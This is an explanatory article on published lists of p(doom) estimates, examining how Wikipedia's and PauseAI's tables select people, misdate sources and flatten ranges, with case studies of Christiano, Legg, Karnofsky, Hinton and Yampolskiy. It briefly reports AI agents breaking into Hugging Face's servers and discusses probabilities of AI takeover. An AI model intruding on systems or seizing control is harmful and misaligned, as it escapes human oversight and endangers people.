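# Public lists of p(doom) estimates

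## What p(doom) lists are and where they came from

P(doom) is a person's stated probability that artificial intelligence (AI) will cause a catastrophe. The notation comes from mathematics, where P(A) is the probability of an event A. AI researchers and the people who debate with them ask one another for their p(doom) and expect a percentage.

The estimates do not all refer to the same event. Some people mean the death of all humans, while others, as Scribner (2026) explained in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to the AI race, uses an even wider definition in its *List of p(doom) values*. It also covers a nuclear war that AI sets off, a cyberattack that leads to social collapse, and a new AI-created biological weapon that kills a large part of the population.

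A p(doom) list is a published table or ranking of named people's p(doom) estimates. Its compiler collects the figures from interviews, podcasts, essays and social media posts, where people gave them at different times and in answer to different questions. In a survey, by contrast, researchers ask everyone in a defined group the same question and count every answer. *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) includes a small example, a five-row table that runs from Sam Altman, chief executive of the AI company OpenAI, at ">0%" to Eliezer Yudkowsky, author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, at ">95%".

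### What sort of number it is

Many familiar probabilities are based on records of past events. Shendruk compares p(doom) with an airline passenger's chance of dying in a crash, which is calculated from more than a hundred years of aviation safety data. Rain forecasts use physics and long weather records. No AI catastrophe of the kind p(doom) refers to has happened, so there is no such record to use. A p(doom) figure instead expresses a degree of belief, meaning how strongly a person expects the event, from 0% (certain it will not happen) to 100% (certain it will). People often give such figures for other one-off events, such as election results and court verdicts. Philosophers call them credences or subjective probabilities.

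There is no agreed method for turning evidence about AI into a p(doom) estimate. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), each figure reflects the speaker's own judgement of how soon AI will advance, how hard it is to make AI systems pursue the aims their makers intend (*alignment*), how well governments will cope, and how things might go wrong.

Since a p(doom) of 10% isn't based on counting anything, it is usually read as a degree of belief, which textbooks define through bets. Someone who believes to degree 10% that it will rain tomorrow should regard $10 as a fair price for a ticket that pays $100 if it rains. *How to define p doom and why it matters*, a post on LessWrong (the discussion forum of the rationalist community, a loose movement interested in sound reasoning and in AI risk), starts from the problem that this definition fails for an apocalypse. Someone quite sure of extinction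 would still refuse the ticket, because the $100 would arrive when no one was left to spend it, and the refusal would make a convinced pessimist look like an optimist. A comparison with a game of chance avoids this problem because nobody has to survive to collect a payout. On that definition, a person with a p(doom) of 10% finds the catastrophe exactly as likely as drawing the one red ball from a bag of ten.

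Some people do calculate their p(doom) from other probabilities. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist and one of the so-called godfathers of AI, told ABC News in Australia in July 2023 that his estimate was around 20%. His inputs included a 50% chance that AI would reach human-level capabilities within a decade and a better-than-even chance that AI, or people, would turn the technology against humanity at scale. Multiplying 50% by 50% gives 25%, close to his estimate, but the inputs are themselves judgements. The economists Growiec and Prettner (2025) split p(doom) into four component probabilities in *The Economics of p(doom)*. They found that no expert had ever estimated any of the four, so they used "rough numerical guesses" chosen to match the totals experts had already announced.

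Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, puts his figure at 10–20%. He told CNN in August 2026 that anybody who estimates such probabilities "is really just making a wild guess". Shendruk calls such an estimate "a hunch with a percent sign". This is a fair description of how the figures arise, whatever one thinks of their value.

### Ranges, means and medians

Many entries in the lists are ranges or bounds rather than single numbers. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, appears in several lists at 10–25%. A speaker who is given a range may not have settled on a figure, may think the answer depends on the definition of doom, or may have given different figures at different times, which the compiler then combined. A reader who shortens "10–90%" to 50% attributes to the speaker a figure they never gave. Altman's ">0%" is true of someone who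 thinks catastrophe is nearly impossible and of someone who thinks it is nearly certain, so it rules out almost nothing.

The way a list of p(doom) estimates is summarized can matter more than any single estimate. Suppose five people give 1%, 4%, 5%, 10% and 80%. The *mean* is the total divided by the number of people, which is 100 divided by 5, or 20%. The *median* is the middle value when the estimates are in order, which is 5%. Four of the five estimates are below the mean. If the highest estimate falls from 80% to 30%, the mean drops by half, to 10%, but the median stays at 5%.

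Estimates of AI risk are lopsided in this way, with many low figures and a few very high ones. In 2023 Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers how probable it was that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the species. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the 1,321 answers had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. Both are correct summaries, but the mean alone doesn't show that at least half of the respondents said 5% or less, and the median alone hides a sizeable group of very worried people.

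### From a forum comment to the news

The earliest known use of the term is in a comment that the programmer Tim Tyler left on LessWrong on 25 May 2009. Tyler asked why p(doom) had "apparently been so consistently overestimated" and suggested attention-seeking as one reason, noting that people had taken notice when the astronomer Martin Rees gave a probability of 0.5 in his book *Our Final Century*. In that discussion, "doom" meant the end of the world in general, not specifically from AI.

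Researchers were meanwhile collecting estimates without using the term p(doom). Between 2017 and 2020, SJ Beard, Thomas Rowe and James Fox compiled the probabilities that scholars had put on existential hazards, meaning events that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. They recorded and assessed the method and evidence behind each estimate. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020) found that researchers in the field kept citing badly made estimates when sounder ones existed. It recommended wider use of structured techniques such as the Delphi method, in which experts estimate separately, see a summary of one another's answers and reasons, and then estimate again.

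Michael Aird, then a researcher working with Convergence Analysis, enlarged the collection in April 2020. In *Database of existential risk estimates*, Aird (2020) wrote that most of his readers had probably already seen figures from a single informal survey of risk researchers, held in 2008. He thought those figures might have influenced major decisions of theirs, as he believed they had influenced his own change of career. He feared an information cascade, in which people adopt a number because others have repeated it. The post therefore linked first to a copy of the spreadsheet without the estimates, so that readers could write down their own before seeing anyone else's. The full database gave as many estimates as he could find, in the hope that they would pull readers in different directions and partly cancel out. Aird called the spreadsheet a "living document" and asked readers to tell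 him where he had misread an estimate. It covered existential risks of every kind, including AI.

The term spread beyond the forums in 2023. OpenAI released its language model GPT-4 in March of that year, Hinton and Bengio began to warn publicly about AI, and in July both Fast Company and ABC News in Australia published explainers on p(doom). Fast Company's headline offered to show readers how to calculate their own score, and ABC's said that the term had begun as "a dark in-joke". In December, Kevin Roose, who also appears in Wikipedia's table, described p(doom) in the New York Times as a grim new Silicon Valley metric. Business Insider later presented it as a score out of 100, on which a high mark makes you a "doomer". Unlike Aird's spreadsheet, this treated the estimate as a way to classify the person who gave it.

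PauseAI's page was up by March 2024. Wikipedia's editors added their own table to the article on p(doom), and by 2025 academic papers included figures copied from both. The press also published roundups, such as eWeek's in June 2025, which had figures for Amodei and Elon Musk.

On 8 September 2026, the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned with a public post accusing the leading AI companies of gambling with people's lives. His colleague Evan Hubinger backed him, giving a p(doom) of more than 10% within a decade. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that Coxon's post had over 110 million views. Two weeks later the Financial Times columnist Tim Harford called the term "suddenly mainstream". He was not sure why Hubinger's post in particular had such an effect, since insiders had said similar things for years. One of his guesses was the timing, as AI agents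 had broken into the servers of the company Hugging Face that summer.

Axios's explanation of the shock matters for how lists should be presented. Inside an AI lab, a p(doom) of 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. People outside hear it as they would hear Boeing's head of safety say that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. They mistake a degree of belief for a measured failure rate, but a sincere 10% belief in disaster is still a reason for alarm.

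### Who makes the lists, and what for

PauseAI's page exists to win supporters. It ranks people's estimates alongside physical dangers such as Russian roulette, and it ends with an appeal to join, on the grounds that readers probably agree, however high their p(doom), that AI companies should not gamble with our future. PauseAI does tell readers that definitions differ and that speakers often leave out the time horizon, the period within which the catastrophe would have to happen. But it has an interest in the overall impression the page gives, and readers should know that before using the page as a reference.

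Wikipedia's table, which volunteers maintain, now lists nearly forty people. Each row gives a name, a figure, a short description of the person and, in most cases, a date and a link to the source. Footnotes give some of the qualifications. The source links make it the easiest of the public lists to check.

Journalists' roundups are much shorter, because the list is an aside in a story about something else. Scribner, writing the day after Hubinger's post, showed that estimates vary widely by quoting a handful of well-known people, including Hinton, Musk and Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety scientist who has said 99.99%. Shendruk printed her five rows to attack the whole practice. Neither piece was meant as a record, and neither gives every figure's date or the exact outcome it refers to.

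The research databases are meant for different readers, people who want to make an estimate or a decision. Aird thought the figures were flawed but probably much more useful than words like "plausible". The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge, which now presents the databases as a tool for researchers, is warier about the general public. In *Key concepts*, its staff advise against repeating the estimates as facts, combining them without studying how they interact, or using them carelessly in very public settings, where less scrupulous people can sensationalise them. The p(doom) lists of the past few years have mostly done what that advice was meant to prevent.

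Users can also compile estimates themselves with search tools. One developer has indexed 392 podcast episodes from 80,000 Hours, AXRP, Dwarkesh Patel's show and others, so a search for p(doom) returns the passages where guests discuss it. The advantage over a table is that users see the argument around each number.

These lists draw on one another. Scribner sent his readers to PauseAI's page for the range of opinion. Growiec and Prettner took the p(doom) figures in their table of scenarios from the same page, and *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) reprints three entries from Wikipedia. Yampolskiy announced a figure of 99.999999% on X in March 2024 with a link to PauseAI's list, and Wikipedia's editors now cite that announcement as a source for his row. A figure that appears on a campaign page, in an encyclopedia and in an academic paper may come from a single interview,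 so a compiler cannot count it as three separate reports.

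## Choosing whom to list

A person gets onto a p(doom) list if they are well known enough to attract interviewers, someone asks them for a figure, they give one, and an editor finds it. People drop out at every step, and those who drop out may think differently about AI from those who are listed. Statisticians call the resulting distortion a *selection effect*.

Who appears on a list depends a good deal on whom interviewers ask. On 29 November 2026 Wikipedia's table had 39 rows, and 15 of them cited a podcast, a video interview or a recorded question session. Four of the 15 came from one show, *Doom Debates*, whose host, Liron Shapira, regularly asks guests "What's your P(doom)?" The four are Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum; the researchers Andrew Critch and David Duvenaud; and Destiny, a live streamer and political commentator. Destiny's 5% comes from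 15 seconds of talk an hour into the episode.

A list may include an interviewer but not the guest. Wikipedia lists the podcast host Lex Fridman at 10%, citing the transcript of his interview with Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, who is not listed. *P(doom) ranges from 10% to 99% depending on who you ask*, the forum post that introduced the search tool for podcast episodes, gives Pichai about 10% as well. Pichai may have given that estimate himself, or the tool may have attributed Fridman's remark to him.

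### Who is missing

Most AI researchers are missing because no journalist or podcaster has asked them. Researchers like them answered the 2023 survey, and their median estimate was 5%. The table also appears to include only one woman, Lina Khan, the former head of the US competition regulator, and it links none of its 39 people to a Chinese AI company.

Other people decline to give a number. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, whom Shendruk quotes, argue that forecasters of AI extinction have no special knowledge that makes their hunches better than anyone else's. Neither appears in Shendruk's table, which is headed "Everyone who's anyone has a p(doom)". The heading is wrong because a list of estimates leaves out people like them, who don't accept that the question should be answered with a number.

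Editors don't treat reluctance to give a p(doom) consistently, however. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, says any guess is a wild one, according to Scribner, but Wikipedia lists him at under 0.01%. Yudkowsky advised against using the term at all, as the title of the LessWrong post *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"* suggests, yet he is in every list discussed here.

A third group gave a figure that the editors missed or passed over. AI Impacts, the research group behind the 2023 survey, collects published estimates on its wiki. They include those of Joseph Carlsmith, who wrote a long report on whether AI systems would seek power and put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2070 above 10%, and Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and Yudkowsky's co-author, who put it at 77%. Neither is in Wikipedia's table, although both gave written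 reasons. Rob Miles, who explains AI safety on YouTube, is also absent, though Shapira, in *Rob Miles, Top AI Safety Educator*, placed him firmly between 10% and 90%. In a debate, the physicist Max Tegmark put his p(doom) above 90% and the policy analyst Dean Ball put his below 0.1%. Wikipedia lists Tegmark but not Ball.

The search-tool post shows how these omissions can build up unintentionally. The range in its title is 10% to 99%, and a commenter objected that people who go on AI safety podcasts, or who use the expression p(doom) at all, tend to have higher estimates than people who don't. The developer agreed, replying that the shows in the index attract guests who already take the problem seriously. Critics such as LeCun seldom appear on them, the developer added, and when they do, they dispute the premise instead of giving a number. Wikipedia's table, which draws on more than podcasts,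 lists nine people below 10%.

### Wikipedia's table, counted

The 39 people do not fall into neat groups, since some of them have run a company, done research and campaigned. The grouping below mostly follows Wikipedia's descriptions of them. It uses one number per person, taking the midpoint of a range (17.5% for Amodei's 10–25%) and the stated figure for a bound (80% for Dan Hendrycks' ">80%"). It leaves out Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, because "over 0%" can't sensibly be converted this way, which leaves 37 numbers. Some of these misrepresent the speaker, so they are no guide to what any one person thinks, but they are good enough to test how much the result depends on who is listed.

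| Group | People | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety researchers and campaigners (13) | Christiano, Critch, Duvenaud, Hendrycks, Hubinger, Irving, Kokotajlo, Krueger, Leahy, Leike, Tegmark, Yampolskiy, Yudkowsky | 80% | 72% |
| Founders and heads of AI companies (8, of whom 6 counted) | Altman, Amodei, Hassabis, Legg, Mann, Mostaque, Musk, Shear | 24% | 25% |
| Other computer scientists and engineers (6) | 15 (a pseudonym), Aaronson, Bengio, Booch, Hinton, LeCun | 8% | 11% |
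| Journalists, writers and broadcasters (6) | Destiny, Fridman, Mowshowitz, Newton, Roose, Silver | 9% | 18% |
| Everyone else (6) | Andreessen, Buterin, Karnofsky, Khan, MacAskill, Ord | 11% | 15% |
| Whole table (39, of whom 37 counted) | | 20% | 36% |

The last group consists of Buterin, Khan, the investor Marc Andreessen, the philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord, and Holden Karnofsky, a former head of a grant-making foundation.

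The 37 numbers have a mean of 36.4% and a median of 20%. That median is four times the survey's, and only seven of the numbers are 5% or less.

The thirteen safety researchers and campaigners make up about a third of the names but nearly 70% of the sum of the estimates. The other 24 people have a median estimate of 11% and a mean of 17%. An editor could therefore halve the table's average by moving the safety specialists to a separate page, or double it by listing only them.

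Neither editor would be obviously wrong. Safety researchers have probably spent more time on the question than anyone else, which is a reason to listen to them. But people who already feared AI were more likely to go into the field, so their high estimates are partly why they work in it. Selection can also lower the estimates of AI researchers in general, because someone who thinks the technology is likely to kill everyone may well choose another career. The survey's 5% is better protected than the list against an editor's preferences, but not against this self-selection.

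Sorting people into groups is also a judgement. Connor Leahy, at 90%, is listed as a safety researcher, but he co-founded EleutherAI, which builds language models, and could just as easily be listed with the company founders. Moving him there raises their mean from 25% to 34%. Hinton's row has two figures, 10–20% after allowing for other people's opinions and over 50% on his own reasoning. The calculation uses the first. Using the second raises the median for the whole table from 20% to 27.5%, because few estimates are close to the median and changing one can move it a long way.

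Editors also remove people. The table once had a row for Roko Mijic, known for a thought experiment about a vengeful AI, with a p(doom) of minus 60% to minus 50%. A probability cannot be negative, so he presumably meant that AI would make humanity safer overall. Editors have since removed the row.

### The same figures with PauseAI's names

PauseAI's list has 22 people, along with four survey averages and five physical dangers for comparison. Eighteen of the 22 are also in Wikipedia's table. The other four are Joep Meindertsma, who founded PauseAI, the forecaster Eli Lifland, the blogger Scott Alexander and the LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman.

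Comparing the people on both lists with those only on Wikipedia's is a cleaner test, because Wikipedia's figures can be used for both groups. The 18 people on both lists have a median of 39% and a mean of 42%, compared with a median of 10% and a mean of 31% for the 19 others. This does not prove that PauseAI's staff chose people for their high figures. Wikipedia's table has kept growing since PauseAI's page went up, so some of the difference may come from who was prominent at the time. But anyone who quotes "the experts" from PauseAI's list is quoting a more worried group than Wikipedia's.

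The two lists differ at the low end. LeCun is the only person at the very bottom of the scale on PauseAI's list, while Wikipedia also has Andreessen at 0%, the software engineer Grady Booch at about 0% and the engineer known as 15 at under 1%. TechRadar's *Top AI researcher says AI will end humanity*, published in April 2024, gave LeCun's figure and added that "no one else is even close to being so optimistic". That was true of the handful of people in the story but not of everyone who had given an estimate, since Wikipedia dates Booch's figure to December 2023. The story ended by sending its readers to "the list".

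A list's title can misdescribe the people on it. PauseAI's French branch, Pause IA, published *Classement p(doom) des scientifiques*, a ranking "of scientists" whose subtitle refers to scientists in the AI sector. It includes Musk, Khan, Buterin and Alexander, none of whom is an AI scientist. The average of such a list might be interesting, but it doesn't represent the views of AI scientists.

### Five rows

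Each choice matters much more in a list of only five names. Shendruk's table has Altman at ">0%", Amodei at 10–25%, Musk at 10–30%, Hendrycks at ">80%" and Yudkowsky at ">95%". Nobody in it is between 30% and 80%. A reader would reasonably conclude that there are two camps, company bosses who see a modest risk and campaigners who expect disaster.

Wikipedia lists several people whose estimates fall in the gap. Paul Christiano (formerly of OpenAI and the US AI Safety Institute), Geoffrey Irving (who has worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the UK's AI Security Institute) and Emad Mostaque (co-founder of Stability AI) are all at 50%. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz is at 70%, the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo at 70–80% and the machine learning professor David Krueger at 75%. Jan Leike, who works on alignment at Anthropic, and Karnofsky both have ranges that cover the whole gap.

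Without Altman's row, the other four estimates in Shendruk's table have a median of 50%, halfway between Musk at 20% and Hendrycks at 80%, a range in which the table lists no one. Shendruk wanted to show that the figures are "all over the place", and five widely spaced entries are enough for that, but they are a poor basis for any statement about how opinion is distributed.

### An audience that chose to come

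People can also select themselves. On 11 March 2026, about 180 people came to a public talk at Harvard on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book by Yudkowsky and Soares. Soares spoke for 13 minutes, then Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, put questions and counterarguments to him for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions. Soares and Kestin invited everyone to fill in the same anonymous questionnaire before and after the event, and 89 people completed it both times.

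Kestin and Soares adapted their main question from the 2023 survey of AI researchers and put it to the audience at a Harvard talk. Before the talk began, the audience's median answer was in the 40–60% band and its mean was 50.5%, compared with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% among the researchers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* lists self-selection first among the likely reasons for the gap, along with several others. The two groups were different kinds of people. The Harvard question told respondents to assume that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded", which probably raised their answers, and it offered seven bands instead of a blank space for a number. AI had also progressed for more than two years between the surveys.

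Another question on the form rules out one of those explanations, differences in wording. It asked whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, in the exact words of a public statement that hundreds of researchers and executives signed in 2023. Before the talk, 93% of the audience agreed. When other surveys used the same words, 70% of 1,001 US voters agreed in 2023 and about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates agreed in 2024. The passage of time might still explain the gaps.

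Audience members who said they had heard little about the arguments arrived about as worried, by their own estimates, as those who called themselves experts. Both groups had chosen to spend an evening on a book with that title. Someone who accepts an invitation to *Doom Debates* has made a similar choice.

Estimates also depend on when people are asked. By the end of the evening the audience's mean had risen to 56.9%, and 29 of the 35 people who changed their answer had raised it. Kestin and Soares acknowledged that social pressure may explain part of the increase, since the audience had just listened to one of the book's authors. According to the title of his *Doom Debates* episode, Destiny raised his p(doom) at the end, and Wikipedia lists that later figure.

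### Figures that exist because of a list

Some people state a number because they have seen a list. An early draft of PauseAI's page, which ran from the lowest figure to the highest, ended with Yudkowsky. In a later draft, PauseAI had added Yampolskiy below him as the most pessimistic. Yampolskiy posted "99.999999%" in March 2024 with a link to the page. The drafts are undated, so it isn't clear whether his post got him onto the list or corrected a row he already had. Either way, the page prompted the post, which other pages then used as evidence.

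Reporters soon picked up the figure. TechRadar put it at the pessimistic end of the scale that April. TweakTown's *AI safety expert predicts a 99.999999% chance of p(doom)* repeated it but guessed that Yampolskiy wanted to raise serious concerns more than to predict certain doom. Windows Central's *Will AI end humanity?* instead gave 99.9%, from his appearance on Fridman's podcast, and illustrated the story with a list of p(doom) values from a Reddit forum. Scribner gives 99.99%. Wikipedia's editors combined the lowest and highest figures into the range "99.9%–99.999999%".

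Across that range, humanity's chance of escaping varies by a factor of 100,000, from one in a thousand at 99.9% to one in a hundred million at 99.999999%. Yampolskiy could not hold both figures as one fixed estimate. He explained them in an interview for Info-Tech Research Group's *Roman Yampolskiy*, when the host asked whether 99.99% was missing a couple of nines. "Keep adding nines," he replied. He said he keeps meeting people who expect doom for reasons independent of his own, and each time he logically has to add another nine.

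If one argument alone makes doom 90% likely, the chance of survival is 10%. With a second, equally strong and completely independent argument, survival requires both to fail, which has a 1% chance (10% of 10%), so doom is 99% likely. A third such argument makes it 99.9% likely, and eight make it 99.999999% likely. But arguments for AI doom are rarely independent. Most assume that someone builds a superintelligent system and that nobody can control it, so if either assumption is wrong, those arguments all fail.

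Yampolskiy stopped short of 100% because one of his arguments might contain a mistake and because people might decide to build only narrow AI tools, though he thinks the second very unlikely. For his highest figure to be right, the chance of either happening has to be less than one in a hundred million, which is far more confidence than anyone can have in an argument about technology that doesn't exist yet. It is better to read the row as "nearly certain" and ignore the decimals. They affect headlines but barely change the average, since replacing one end of his range with the other changes the mean of the 37 numbers by less than 0.003 points.

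### Rules to set before collecting

Every rule for choosing whom to list has drawbacks, and none eliminates selection effects. But a compiler can decide who qualifies before looking at anyone's estimate, print the rule above the list, and apply it even to people whose estimates are inconvenient.

Listing everyone who holds a particular post gives the compiler the least discretion. The list might cover the chief executives of the companies that train the most capable models, with "no figure found" for any who haven't given one, so that readers can see how many estimates are missing. Such a list would be short and might not be very informative. Applied to Wikipedia's table, the rule would keep Altman, Amodei, Hassabis and Musk, and two of their four entries would be "over 0%". All four also have businesses to promote or protect, which may influence the figures they give publicly.

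A compiler who wants the views of people who understand the technology could list only people who have published AI research. This would admit LeCun and Hinton and exclude Destiny, but it would also exclude Ord, who wrote a book on existential risk, and Khan, who had the power to regulate AI companies. The list would also reflect the profession's bias, whether that raises or lowers the estimates.

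Requiring a written argument for each estimate would favour Carlsmith and Soares over people who gave a number in passing, and would let readers check the reasoning behind each row. Such a list would probably lean towards high figures, since people who think the risk is negligible seldom write long reports about it. It would also leave out most of the famous names and so lose many readers.

A compiler who includes every estimate they can find, as Aird tried to do for existential risks in general, avoids judging who matters, but the list then depends on where they look. A search for "p(doom)" finds people who use the term, as the podcast index showed, so the compiler also needs to search for phrases such as "extinction" and "loss of control", and to record which sources they covered. The search has no natural end, so the list needs a closing date.

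A quota of equal numbers of worried and unworried people works well for introducing readers to the arguments. But the compiler's choice of proportions determines the average, so a list made this way should never include a mean or median.

The most demanding option is to take a list that someone else made for another purpose, such as the speakers at a particular conference, and write to everyone on it. This is close to running a survey. It takes far longer than collecting quotations, and many people won't reply. Even among the Harvard audience, who were there in person, only about half filled in both forms.

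Whichever rule a compiler adopts, they should mark estimates that people gave in response to another list. For example, the compiler would keep Yampolskiy's post, note that he was responding to PauseAI's page, and look for an interview where he explained the figure, to cite alongside the post.

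## Recording what each person said

After choosing the names, the compiler needs a figure for each one, taken from something the person said or wrote. Those original words are the *source statement*, and the table row made from them is the *entry*. A source statement usually answers a particular question, rests on an assumption or two and includes some hesitation. Very little of that fits into a table cell, so the compiler has to decide what to keep, and someone who reads only the table cannot tell what is missing.

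### A fourteen-year-old answer

Wikipedia's table lists Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, at "c. 5–50%", with the date 23 May 2025. The citation leads to written answers he gave in May 2011 to someone who was emailing AI experts about the risks of AI.

The interviewer asked Legg for the probability of "negative/extremely negative consequences as a result of badly done AI", and explained that "negative" meant human extinction. Legg replied that it depended a lot on definitions. He thought humanity would probably die out eventually and that technology would play some part in it, but that extinction within a year of human-level AI was very different from extinction within a million years. He wrote that he didn't know the probability of extinction within a year. "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%," he wrote, adding that he didn't think anybody had a good estimate.

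Legg gave the two numbers as examples of what the probability might be, to show how little he knew. The entry turns them into a range, as if he had worked out that the probability lay between them. It also omits the one-year limit and the interviewer's assumption that someone had built the AI badly. The previous section's calculation counted Legg at the midpoint, 27.5%, which is too precise for an answer that included "I don't know". Another of his answers to the same interviewer, in which he called AI his "number 1 risk for this century", is a better guide to his attitude.

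Legg's date is wrong because Wikipedia's citation gives two dates, 17 May 2011 for the post and 23 May 2025 for the day an editor retrieved it, and the table uses the second. The table makes the same mistake for Marc Andreessen, whose row has the day in June 2024 when an editor retrieved a New Yorker article from March, and for Benjamin Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, whose date is two days late. Those two errors are harmless, but Legg's makes a remark from 2011 look like the recent opinion of a senior Google executive.

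Nine of the 39 rows have no date. Dario Amodei's row pairs an old figure with a new date. Sizzltek's *P(doom)*, a copy of Wikipedia's article from the summer of 2025, already listed his estimate as about 10–25%, citing a New York Times article and a social media post, both from 2023. The current row gives the same range but dates it 17 September 2025, the day Axios published his remark that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". An editor seems to have updated the citation and the date but not the range.

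### What a range stands for

Holden Karnofsky's entry, "10–90%", has the right date, 29 August 2022, but the range comes from his description of overconfidence and isn't his own estimate. In a post that day, he considered what would happen if someone developed *transformative AI*, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did, very soon and in a world much like the present one. He called this way of thinking a *nearcast*. He found the question hard even in this simplified form, and wrote that he didn't "have much sympathy for someone who's highly confident" that AI would or would not take over, by which he meant anyone who put the odds under 10% or over 90%.

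Karnofsky was saying which of other people's estimates he thought were overconfident. His own could have been 15% or 85%. The remark was also about the chance of takeover if powerful AI arrives soon, so it doesn't account for the chance that such AI takes decades or never comes.

Sizzltek's copy of the table lists Karnofsky at 50%, citing a Spectator article from March 2024, and an academic paper from 2025 gives the same figure. Nobody explained the 50%, but it is probably the midpoint of his 10–90% range. By October 2026, Wikipedia's editors had gone back to Karnofsky's post, put the range in the table and quoted his sentence in a footnote. Without the footnote, "10–90%" would look like the view of someone who hasn't made up his mind. Sizzltek's copy also lists Yoshua Bengio at 50%, which was an input to his calculation, instead of the 20% he announced. Editors have since corrected that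 too.

Identical ranges can have different origins. Wikipedia's table lists Legg, the theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson, and Emmett Shear, who was briefly OpenAI's chief executive, at 5–50%. Aaronson's footnote explains that his figure depends on the definition of doom and covers every way in which humans might doom themselves with AI playing a "causal role". He may have a fairly firm figure for each definition, whereas Legg had none for any. Shear's row has no explanation. Jan Leike and Karnofsky are both at 10–90%, but the table doesn't show whether they meant the same thing by it. Yampolskiy's range combines two figures he gave on separate occasions.

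An entry that gives a range needs a few words explaining it, such as "depends on definition" or "range he considers reasonable for others", because punctuation alone can't show what the range means. If the speaker gave no indication of what it means, the compiler can label it "unexplained range".

### One interview, two headlines

In late April 2023 Paul Christiano, who had led work on aligning language models at OpenAI, gave an interview to the podcast *Bankless*. Two news outlets reported it on 3 May with different figures in their headlines. Fortune published *OpenAI's former top safety researcher says there's a '10 to 20% chance'* (Bove, 2023), and the Independent published *ChatGPT creator says there's 50% chance AI ends in 'doom'* (Cuthbertson, 2023).

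Both headlines are based on the interview, in which Christiano said there was perhaps a 10 to 20% chance of an AI takeover in which many or most humans die. He also said that, overall, it was "more up to a 50-50 chance of doom" shortly after AI systems reach human level. Bove printed both remarks, while Cuthbertson printed only the second. Wikipedia's editors cited Cuthbertson, so Christiano's row has 50% and the date of Cuthbertson's article.

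On 27 April, a few days before those stories, Christiano published his own breakdown, in which he tried to answer the many versions of the question in one place. *Graphical representations of Paul Christiano's doom model*, a forum post that redraws his figures as charts, lists the figures as follows, where "powerful AI" means AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete.

| What happens | Probability | How it breaks down |
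|---|---|---|
| AI takes over | 22% | 15% by systems that people build; 7% later, by systems that AI builds |
| Most humans die within ten years of powerful AI | 20% | 11% because of a takeover; 9% for other reasons, such as more destructive wars |
| Humanity irreversibly messes up its future within ten years of powerful AI | 46% | 22% takeover; 9% mass death without a takeover; 15% other failures, such as a permanent dystopia |

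The rows overlap, so their percentages can't be added together. More than half of the 20% in the middle row comes from deaths caused by a takeover, which the 22% already includes. The bottom row avoids counting these twice by including only the 9% chance of deaths without a takeover (22 + 9 + 15 = 46).

Christiano therefore has at least three figures, and the lists show the highest. That choice is defensible because the highest figure is also the broadest and the closest to what he called "doom" on the podcast. But a reader who takes p(doom) to mean extinction will get a number more than twice his estimate for mass death. Almost a third of the 46% comes from futures in which AI hasn't taken over and most people are still alive.

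Wikipedia's editors deal with this in a footnote, which gives Christiano's estimates as about 50% for an irreversibly bad future and about 20% each for AI takeover and human extinction, and notes that they partly overlap. But Christiano's 20% was for the death of most humans, which he told a reader meant more than half, so it includes outcomes in which billions survive. The editors' wording is understandable, because Christiano himself used "extinction" loosely in one line of his breakdown.

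He also called his numbers best guesses and said he might answer 50% one day, 66% the next and 33% the day after. He said only the 15% for a takeover by AI systems that people build had much to do with his job. He didn't recommend deferring even to that estimate, and "definitely" not to the others, which include the 50% that went into the lists.

In September 2026 Christiano joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that oversees OpenAI, and its committee on safety and security. Wikipedia still describes him as a former head of research at the US AI Safety Institute. His *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board* (2026) gives new figures, a 4% risk over the next year and 15% over the next three, alongside a warning of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control".

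Christiano became more worried between 2023 and 2026, but a compiler who replaced his 50% with the more recent 15% would make him look less worried. In 2023 he put the total chance of an AI takeover, with no deadline, at 22%. In 2026 he put the chance of losing control within the next three years alone at 15%. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) contrasted the newer statement with his long-standing belief that AI would take off fairly gradually and that people would make it safe. A compiler should keep the 2023 entry, add a new one under its own date, and note what each percentage refers to.

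### Hinton's two figures

Geoffrey Hinton has answered the question many times, in several forms. In 2023 an interviewer asked him for the chances of AI "just wiping out humanity" and whether one could put a number on it. Hinton said it was between "naught percent and 100 percent", laughed, and said it was "not inconceivable". Reporters so often quoted only "not inconceivable" that someone wrote a forum post, *Geoffrey Hinton—Full "not inconceivable" quote*, to restore the context.

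He was more specific on 27 June 2024, in a question session at METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do. He said he actually thought the existential risk was more than 50%, but that he didn't say so because other people thought it was lower. He gave about 10 to 20% as a plausible figure that "takes into account the opinions of everybody I know".

The over-50% figure is an *independent impression*, which is what a person believes from their own reasoning before giving weight to others' opinions. The 10–20% figure is an *all-things-considered view*, which also accounts for disagreement among other informed people. The same person can consistently hold both. For example, a doctor may be fairly sure of a diagnosis, then become less sure after hearing that three colleagues doubt it, even if she finds no fault in her own reasoning.

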